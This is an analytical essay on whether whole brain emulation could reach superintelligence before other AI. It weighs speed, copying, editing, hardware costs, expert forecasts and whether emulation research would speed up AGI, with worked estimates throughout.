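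Some scientists want to define "twin" more strictly. In The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick says that a twin must represent one particular person and stay connected to that person's brain through data, which rules out a model fitted once and then left unchanged.

Researchers looking for learning principles can use a digital twin mainly as a quick substitute for an animal. They can show the Stanford model millions of images, find the one that is predicted to excite a neuron most, and then test it on the mouse. This shows what a neuron responds to, but not how it came to respond that way. To find the brain's learning rules, researchers would need recordings of the same neurons before, during and after learning, and measurements of how their synapses changed.

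## From one emulated mind to superintelligence

Even if one of these routes produces an emulation that thinks and learns as well as the person it copies, the convergence argument still depends on getting from this human-level machine to an intellect much better than any human's. The emulation's owners could try running it faster, running many copies of it, or editing it.

Bostrom distinguishes weak superintelligence, which has about the same abilities as a human brain but is much faster, from strong superintelligence, which is also better at thinking. He expected a fast upload to be the weak kind at first, and thought someone might then improve its architecture to reach the strong kind. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed could do a century of thinking in about five weeks, but it would still fail at problems that the original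 brain could not solve in any amount of time.

### Running faster

Bostrom argued that better hardware alone would produce weak superintelligence. If processors double in speed every 18 months, an AI running the same software thinks twice as fast after 18 months. Such doubling was a natural assumption in 1998, but individual processors have gained speed much more slowly since the mid-2000s. Most of the growth in computing power now comes from running more processors in parallel, which speeds up a brain model only if the processors can exchange signals quickly enough.

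Take an emulation spread over 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is about the middle of the estimates based on memory. Each chip holds 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron needs about 345 operations for every simulated 0.1 milliseconds. One step therefore takes

4.3 × 10⁶ × 345 / (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 22 microseconds

At human speed the chip has 100 microseconds per step, so the emulation could run at most 4.5 times faster, even if signals between chips took no time. Lower-precision arithmetic might double that. Adding chips would leave each with fewer neurons to update, but at 100 times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to pass between machines in a large cluster. Sending spikes in batches would help somewhat. Running thousands of times faster than a human would probably require different hardware, such as optoelectronic machines, which engineers have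 so far built only on a very small scale.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a society of emulations ("ems") and assumes that the hardware cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed. On today's chips this assumption fails near human speed, because most of the 20,000 chips are needed to store synapses, so halving the speed would save no chips. Hanson expects memory to set a minimum cost, but only at extremely low speeds. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives his middle estimate of that speed as one ten-billionth of human speed. Programmers could get closer to that figure by moving a slow emulation's synapses to cheap disks.

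Hanson expects a typical em to run about 1,000 times faster than a human. At that speed, two ems would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes 0.1 milliseconds to travel 15 kilometres and back, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second.

Physical experiments slow down fast minds even more. If a fraction f of a project is thinking and the rest is waiting for the physical world, a mind that thinks s times faster finishes the project

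1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times sooner. With 80% thinking and a thousandfold speed-up, that is only about five times sooner. A mathematician would gain far more than someone running a five-year drug trial. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from a technology think tank, sets out to refute a list of such limits by Anders Sandberg, which includes experiments, bandwidth and the speed of light. Better planning and simulation can certainly replace some experiments, but cells still take time to grow.

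Hanson doesn't think speed would do much for economic growth. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he pointed out that the first uploads would work mostly with ordinary people and with machinery designed for human reactions, so being much faster might not be worth the extra cost. His blog post *Fast Em Bosses* adds that minds that often talk to each other would benefit from running at similar speeds. A fast em would also age quickly. Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, and at 1,000 times human speed, three centuries pass in 110 days. Its owners could restart it from an earlier copy, but it would lose whatever it had learned since.

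The most dramatic claim about speed is that each increase brings the next one sooner. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version from an essay that Yudkowsky later marked obsolete. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are AIs running on the computers they design, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one, then six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. But if six months of each doubling go to building factories and testing chips, no doubling can take less than six months. Progress would still be remarkable but not explosive, with ten doublings taking about eight years instead of the 20 they would take at the old pace.

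### Making copies

Hanson's 1994 essay is mainly about copying. Once an upload runs, its owners can copy it as often as they can pay for hardware, and each copy starts with all the original's skills. In his example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever a copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. Investors then lend money for more copies until contract lawyers' wages fall to about that level. Many contract lawyers might then be copies of one person.

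In the later book, Hanson expects wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and supporting services. He also expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

Bostrom saw a related advantage in copying skills. When one AI excels in some field, others can load its program or connection strengths instead of training from scratch. Emulations could share skills this way only by copying a whole mind. If one copy has studied chemistry and another law, nobody knows how to combine their synaptic changes into a mind that knows both, so the emulations would have to teach each other, as people do.

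Copies also share the original's blind spots. Suppose N copies each estimate some quantity, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. Averaging their answers reduces the variance of the error to

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

of what it was for one copy. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand copies are only about as good as two independent people. Nobody knows what ρ would be for real emulations, and it would depend on the task. Hanson expected large families of copies to be at a disadvantage in creative work for this reason, although he also thought that someone with a million copies would try harder to be different. Copies do better when they can divide the work, for instance by each running a different experiment.

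Scanning more people would add variety, but it could be expensive. Schons's estimate for the first human connectome is about $100 billion, and later ones would have to become much cheaper. Hanson warned that if scanning costs far more than copying, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Cheap copying would then favour the lack of variety that makes copies less useful for research.

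More researchers can't always replace more time, either. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of a talk Sandberg gave with Carl Shulman, argued that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, because some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. He noted that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. AI has progressed rapidly since then, and much of that progress came from training larger networks on more hardware. That makes the comparison look too pessimistic about hardware, but the point about the order of discoveries still holds.

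It is also doubtful whether a crowd of copies would be a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects; you can't have a conversation with the scientific community, for example. Copies might cooperate much more closely than employees do. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could be extremely powerful but might still have only one person's ideas.

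### How many copies the world's chips could run

At 20,000 H100s each, 1,000 emulations running at human speed would need 20 million chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that estimate to January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Google the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or about a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. By this second estimate, 1,000 emulations would use every AI chip in the world.

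| H100-equivalents | Human emulations | Ordinary AI models, at 8–16 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 1,250–2,500 |
| 200,000 (one very large cluster in 2025) | 10 | 12,500–25,000 |
| 15 million (world, January 2026) | 750 | 0.9–1.9 million |
| 20 million | 1,000 | 1.25–2.5 million |

The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 34 million by October 2026. That would be enough to run 1,700 emulations if nobody used the chips for anything else, or 17 if one percent of them were available.

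The last column of the table understates what ordinary AI can do with the same chips, since each running model can serve many users at once. But the comparison matters only for work that such models can do as well as a person. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario that begins with an assumed 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. Matching them with emulations would take the equivalent of 900,000 people thinking at normal speed. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that is 18 billion H100s. Even if each emulation ran 4.5 times faster on the same chips, the total would be 4 billion.

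The price is just as discouraging. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. Based on the power use of the world's AI chips, it would draw at least 13 megawatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts. Hanson's contract lawyer might charge $200 an hour, so computing would have to become about 200 times cheaper before an emulation of the lawyer could cover its own computing bill. If the price halved every two years, that would take about 15 years.

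### Editing the emulation

Improving the quality of an emulated mind, rather than its speed or the number of copies, requires changes to the emulation itself. Chalmers calls a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent systems. Machine learning seems extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. He compares emulation to ordinary reproduction, which doesn't seem extendible because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

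Improving an emulation on purpose requires knowing which changes would help, and copying a brain was supposed to avoid the need for that kind of knowledge. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore assumes that people will find only a limited set of useful "tweaks" and won't be able to reorganise emulated minds more deeply.

The best reply is that emulation allows trial and error on a scale that is impossible with living brains. Hanson suggested in 1994 that experimenters could give an emulation the equivalent of drugs and rerun the experiment from identical starting points, though he did not recommend this. The emulated person would have good reason to object. Medical trials compare different people, whose differences hide small effects. To detect an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation, a typical trial needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups. If repeated runs of one emulation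 varied only a fifth as much as different people do, 63 runs per group would be enough to detect the same improvement. Experimenters could save the successful version, discard the others and try the next change.

But 126 simultaneous runs would occupy 2.5 million H100s, and the result might apply to only one brain. Some changes would also take a long time to judge. An altered learning rule might improve memory for a week but cause a breakdown after a year, and an emulation that can't run much faster than a person would take most of that year to show the problem. Drugs give another reason for caution, since stimulants such as modafinil improve healthy people's performance only slightly.

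An emulation allows changes that no drug can make, such as adding neurons or connections. Bostrom argued that humans surpassed other apes through changes to a few basic settings, which suggests that further changes of this kind might increase intelligence substantially. However, evolution made those changes to brains that then grew and learned from infancy. A scanned adult brain is already wired, and if experimenters added 10% more neurons, the new ones would have no useful connections until they were trained. Hanson doubted that early upload technology could model how a child's brain develops, so experimenters might have no way to grow an improved brain from the beginning.

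Researchers could also study an emulation to understand how it works. They could record every neuron, undo any change and repeat any moment, which would remove most of the practical obstacles in neuroscience. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment shows that complete access doesn't guarantee understanding, but it would very likely help at least somewhat. Trial and error seems likely to produce modest improvements fairly soon, while strong superintelligence would probably require a theory of how the brain thinks.

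If emulations instead helped people find an extendible method, as Chalmers suggests they might, strong superintelligence might not be an edited emulation at all.

Even a successful edit might not start a chain of further improvements. Chalmers points out that the argument for such a chain assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation improved on the last by 10%, intelligence would double in about seven generations. But if the gains were 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and kept halving, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

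### When the hardware arrives first

How suddenly one emulated mind could lead to superintelligence depends partly on whether the hardware or the software is ready first. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the common argument that cheap computing power will lead to human-level AI within about two decades. In his summary, Sandberg explains what follows if the software lags behind the hardware.

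If hardware is scarce when the first human-level AI works, the project will need nearly all the computing power it can afford to run a single copy. More copies, or faster ones, have to wait for more hardware, so growth starts slowly. If the software arrives years after the hardware, its owners can run many copies at once. Forecasters call this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". When a fixed budget buys twice as much computing every T years, and the software arrives D years after that budget could first run one mind, the number of copies it can run immediately is

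2^(D/T)

With a doubling time of two years, a ten-year delay gives 32 copies and a twenty-year delay about 1,000.

Salamon (2011) made the same argument about speed, suggesting that if the software arrives late, it might run far faster than human thought from the start. For emulations on current chips, it would be easier to use spare hardware to run more copies than to run each one faster.

Sandberg noted that an overhang could also develop for brain emulation if neuroscience held it back. He considered sudden change dangerous because society would have little time to prepare, and suggested working harder on scanning and related neuroscience so that emulation might arrive while hardware was still scarce. Hanson had argued in 1994 that political delays would make the transition more sudden because computers would keep improving during them. Large enough computing clusters already exist but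 a human connectome doesn't, so the delay may already have begun.

A sudden jump also requires the first emulation to work well. Hanson expected that models that got important details wrong, such as how hormones affect emotions, would go mad or attempt suicide. Years of faulty versions would give people some warning, but computers would keep improving in the meantime.

Existing chips are also already in use, so an emulation would have to be worth more than the work it displaced. At $40,000 an hour, the first one would be an expensive scientific instrument, and a second copy would be hard to justify. If computing prices halved every two years until 2050, which is not guaranteed, the same emulation would cost about $10 an hour. If emulation first worked in 2030, the number of copies would therefore grow slowly as prices fell. If it first worked in 2050, emulations could compete with most skilled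 workers as soon as their owners found enough chips.

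## Would a brain-derived route arrive first

An emulation that first worked in 2050 would also have to compete with whatever other AI existed by then. The last premise of the convergence argument holds that a brain-derived route will arrive before other kinds of AI or speed them up. Its supporters may mean that an emulated human brain will run on a computer before anyone reaches human-level AI by other means, that knowledge of brains will speed up other AI, or that brain-derived methods will arrive first only if today's methods stall.

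Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the claims can even conflict. The more that progress towards emulation speeds up other AI, the less likely emulation is to come first.

### A working example to copy

The best argument for emulation is that human-level intelligence already exists in brains, and researchers can take a brain apart to see what it contains. A team copying a brain can check each part against the original, while an AI developer whose system fails has no working version to compare it with. In 2008 emulation also had a clearer goal than AI research, as Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out. They adopted Nick Szabo's idea of a "falsifiable design", which requires anyone proposing an untested technology to list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. An emulation project can write such a list, including, for example, whether larger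 synapses are always stronger. In 2008 it would have been much harder to write one for human-level AI.

AI researchers now test their systems constantly. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's flagship model had scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize did not claim that the model had reached general intelligence. Such tests track improvement well, but even a perfect score doesn't show how far a system is from human level.

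Emulation researchers can measure how far they are from a complete map. The largest mapped human sample is about one cubic millimetre, so a whole brain is about twenty doublings away. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists as unknown how much a model would improve with a given amount and quality of data, so nobody can say how much progress towards a working mind a given mapped volume represents. Emulation's goal is still better defined than AI's, but AI now has better tests of whether the product works.

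### Birds and aeroplanes

Engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds, and more than a century after the first powered flight, nobody has built a full working copy of a bird. Many people likewise expect engineers to reach human-level intelligence without copying brains, and Schons draws the same comparison when he likens language models to aeroplanes.

But aircraft designers did learn from birds. Otto Lilienthal based his gliders on measurements of birds' wings, and the Wright brothers watched how soaring birds twisted their wing tips to keep their balance. This is a precedent for borrowing principles from brains, but not for copying a brain.

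A defender of emulation can answer that aircraft designers could work on lift, thrust and control separately, whereas nobody knows how to divide intelligence into comparable parts, and that copying makes most sense when theory is missing. This answer was stronger in 2008, before developers produced capable systems by training large networks, also without a full theory of why they work.

Even if the analogy with flight holds, emulation could still come first in one sense. No aeroplane can land on a twig or refuel on seeds, as birds do, and AI might similarly outdo people at most paid work but lack some human ability for years. An emulation could then be the first machine with the full range of human abilities, though other AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

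### Few people and little money

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts funding specific to emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Four large technology companies plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, roughly 20,000 times as much (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because much of the $725 billion pays for data centres that serve customers, and emulation researchers also benefit from microscopes, processors and AI software that other people paid to develop.

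Supporters can reply that a neglected field might advance quickly with proper funding. Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for an industrial-scale programme to record and map whole insect or fish brains, a small sum for an AI company. But Schons also argues that the field could not absorb a billion dollars quickly, because hiring, training and building laboratories takes years, and expects extra money to have almost no useful effect if human-level AI is less than five years away.

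### Forecasts for emulation

In January 2026 Schons estimated that a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and writes that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not reproduce anyone's memories.

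The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. Its article adds little independent support, because it describes the survey Schons led and quotes one of his co-authors.

Other forecasts vary enormously. Robert McIntyre, who led the prize-winning preservation of a pig's brain, was the most optimistic speaker in the record of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). He discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three of those five years have passed, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. At the other extreme, the neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed about memory gave a median date of about 2045 for emulating even a worm and about 2125 for a human. Sandberg's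 own median for the necessary technology is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

The neuroscientists know how difficult the biology is, but few of them work on emulation, and some may have assumed that research would continue at its present pace. Schons has studied costs and trends in much more detail, but people who spend a year on a roadmap may be unusually hopeful about it. Neither has a record of successful forecasts in this field, because nobody has completed a faithful emulation of any animal.

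### Forecasts for other AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in time a skilled person would need, before a model fails at it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above that.

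The January results implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. At four months per doubling, a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in mid-2027. But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can mark. Most jobs also involve unclear goals, other people and results that take months to judge.

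AI also does a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these estimates. In an outside study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results.

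Forecasters interpret such evidence very differently. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* that Jack Clark saw about a 60% chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032.

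*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

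| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | convincing mouse emulation | 2030s, perhaps ten years later |
| Schons | human emulation | late 2040s, perhaps 20–50 years later |
| Sandberg | technology for human emulation | 2064 (median) |
| Surveyed neuroscientists | human emulation | about 2125 (median) |
| Metaculus | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
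| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 (median) |

The memo claims that forecasts for AGI and emulation have "essentially no overlap", and that nearly everyone who has considered the matter agrees. The table doesn't quite support this, because Schons's emulation forecast of the late 2040s is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates for AGI. But this compares an optimistic forecast for emulation with a cautious one for AI. The definition of success is also less demanding for emulation. Emulating one lawyer would count, whereas the institute's AGI must outperform top professionals in every occupation, which no single person does. AI as capable as one ordinary person could therefore arrive well before the institute's AGI.

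Even cautious forecasts for AI make it unlikely that emulation will come first. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80% and half of that falls before 2050, there is a 60% chance that AGI will not exist by 2050. Suppose emulation has a 10% chance of working by then. If the two are independent, the chance that emulation exists in 2050 and AGI doesn't is

0.1 × 0.6 = 6%

The total chance of emulation coming first by 2050 would be slightly higher, because both might arrive by then, with emulation first. The 10% is an assumption, and combining medians from a survey is a rough method. Someone who expected AGI in the early 2030s would get a much lower figure.

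### If advanced AI comes first

Advanced AI could help researchers finish an emulation, so the arrival dates of the two are not really independent. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulation would take at least about a year after AGI. It assumes that AI could by then remove every obstacle except physical ones. Tracing neurons would cost almost nothing, and the remaining time would be spent growing cells, preparing tissue and photographing it.

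| Step | Estimate | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | two to four batches of laboratory-grown neurons, each taking 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | at least one scan, a working emulation and a comparison with real behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | chemical preparation, imaging and reconstruction |

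The steps mostly have to be done in sequence. The low estimates add up to seven months and the high ones to 20. The memo's own estimate is roughly six months if everything works the first time, but it describes more than 12 months as more realistic. Its author worked out many of the figures with Claude's help and presents them as rough.

**Finding the rules.** According to the memo, nobody knows how many measurements it would take to find the rules. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Simulating the molecules in a synapse could replace some experiments, but it currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. Neurons in a dish may also follow different rules from neurons in a living brain. Some changes in the brain take months, and researchers can't observe them any faster. The low estimate therefore requires simulations to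 replace nearly all the slow experiments.

Testing on a mouse could also take longer, because a fault in a learning rule may become apparent only after a year of experience. Even at five times normal speed, each test would last more than two months. The memo suggests that a cautious team might also want to test on monkeys before scanning a person.

The scan is mainly a manufacturing problem. Finishing it in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, each faster than any yet built at the required resolution. Finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000, at a cost of about $10–19 billion. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. They could build the new ones during the earlier steps, but they would have to expand production more than a hundredfold within months.

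A year therefore looks like a reasonable lower limit, and several years seem more likely. The estimate also counts from the arrival of AI that can solve all the intellectual problems, which is closer to superintelligence than to the first human-level system. If several years separated the two, the delay after human-level AI would be longer. The field's work before AGI could shorten the delay, but the memo's guess is that all of it would save only half a month to three months.

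Schons is more sceptical about how much AI can help. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Laboratory workers need years of hands-on training, and experiments on human brain tissue raise ethical problems that computing power can't solve. But he is commenting on recent AI progress, while the memo assumes far more capable AI and about $10 billion for equipment.

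If AGI arrived in 2032, emulation might therefore follow in the 2030s, well before Schons's date, but it would still come second. For emulation to come first with AI's help, AI would have to become good enough to solve most of its scientific problems, then stay below human level for at least as long as the physical work takes.

### If current methods stall

Some researchers expect AI progress to slow. Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, September 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Measurements up to autumn 2026 show no clear stall, though METR's tests can no longer measure the newest systems properly.

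A stall would help brain-inspired algorithms more than emulation. AI companies could test a newly discovered learning rule within weeks on computers they already own. On most forecasts, emulation would need the stall to last for decades, and researchers would have to work without the help of better AI during that time. Brain research would also have to produce results before any other new approach did. If language models reached a limit, most AI researchers would probably try different training methods or architectures first, because those experiments are cheap and familiar.

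Governments could also stop AI development deliberately. The memo considers a global moratorium the best case for funding emulation. Its author gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle, and a further 10% chance that politics would then permit a moratorium, or 1% for both. The moratorium would also have to last. If it has the same chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that it survives for the T months needed to build an emulation is

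e^(−hT)

If moratoriums of this kind last 12 months on average, a moratorium has a 37% chance of outlasting a 12-month project and a 14% chance of outlasting a 24-month one. The political percentages are guesses, but the calculation shows how sensitive the plan is to delay.

### Whether emulation research speeds up other AI

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses technologies that are linked, in the sense that developing one strongly tends to bring about the other. A project aimed at emulation might discover some of the brain's methods long before it could copy a whole person, and AI developers could use those methods straight away. Bostrom worried that the resulting AI might be less safe than either an emulation or a system designed from scratch.

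Some of the thirty researchers invited to the 2023 workshop hoped that faster progress on emulation could produce software minds with human values before other AI became dangerous. Foresight Institute records a concern that the neuroscience involved would advance AI without making it safer, and says there was no consensus on this.

Two documents from 2026 reach very different conclusions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. It multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the project's share of one year's relevant neuroscience funding:

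0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Its low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. The 3% comes partly from a list of important AI methods, few of which owe much to brain research, and partly from budgets. The memo argues that if neuroscience contributed much more, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not paying for it. The 7% assumes the world spends $1–2 billion a year on relevant neuroscience. With the $0.5 billion that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* gives for basic neuroscience, the central estimate would rise to only about two days.

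The memo also considers a sudden breakthrough. If neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of finding something that brings AGI forward by five years, it saves one year per decade on average, and its share of AI progress rises from 3% to 10%. The $100 million would then bring AGI forward by about two and a half days. This average hides the risk, because nearly all of the average comes from a small chance of a very large jump.

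*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true human emulation would have to reproduce whatever makes people intelligent, including their ability to learn. Researchers would find the pieces gradually, perhaps starting with an accurate model of a neuron, then a learning rule, then a working region of cortex. The essay predicts that some of these pieces would be powerful well before the whole brain works, and that AI companies would be better than brain researchers at exploiting them. It also holds that AGI would most likely wipe out humanity, so bringing it forward does great harm. On this view, a project does the most damage if it solves many of the problems but not all of them.

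Researchers might try to avoid this by copying a brain without understanding it. The essay argues that they would still have to build the copying tools, which others could use on smaller pieces of a brain. They would probably also use machine learning to fill gaps in their data, which could make the model more capable without making it more human. Leaving out long-term learning would remove much of the danger, but the author thinks such a copy would be about as useful as a current language model.

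Both conclusions can be true. The memo averages over all outcomes of a modest investment, most of which are failures. The essay describes what happens on the way to success. If a $100 million project had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a method that brought AGI forward by five years, the average effect would be just under two days. With a one in 20 chance, it would be three months.

The choice between those odds depends on whether the past is a good guide. The memo relies on neuroscience's small recent contribution to AI. The essay doesn't dispute that record, but attributes it to brain research not having got far enough to offer much. The memo also treats a dollar spent on emulation as equivalent to an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience, whereas the essay is about work aimed directly at the mechanisms of intelligence. Partial copies of the brain will help AI developers only if,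 as the essay assumes, the brain has valuable methods that they lack and would not soon find for themselves.

A company called Flourish now reportedly has $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm". This weakens the memo's argument from budgets, because it suggests that some investors do think neuroscience has something valuable to offer AI. But if Flourish or a similar company found the algorithm first, an emulation project would have less left to discover.

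In a discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes agreed with its main argument but defended mapping connectomes. He thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that thousands of small studies have already measured most of what a large map would show about it. He is more interested in the steering subsystem, which supplies inborn drives and may explain how people come to care about one another. He says it contains a few thousand groups of neurons, of which researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years, but a connectome could show which ones to study first.

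Byrnes would accept a small risk of speeding up AGI in return for a better chance of making it safe. The essay's author gives much more weight to delay, and doubts that research funders can tell which projects are worth the risk. The author was less certain about connectomics than about complete emulation projects. The author conceded that the existing map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex might support Byrnes's position if it is already good enough, though human cortex might still contain something new.
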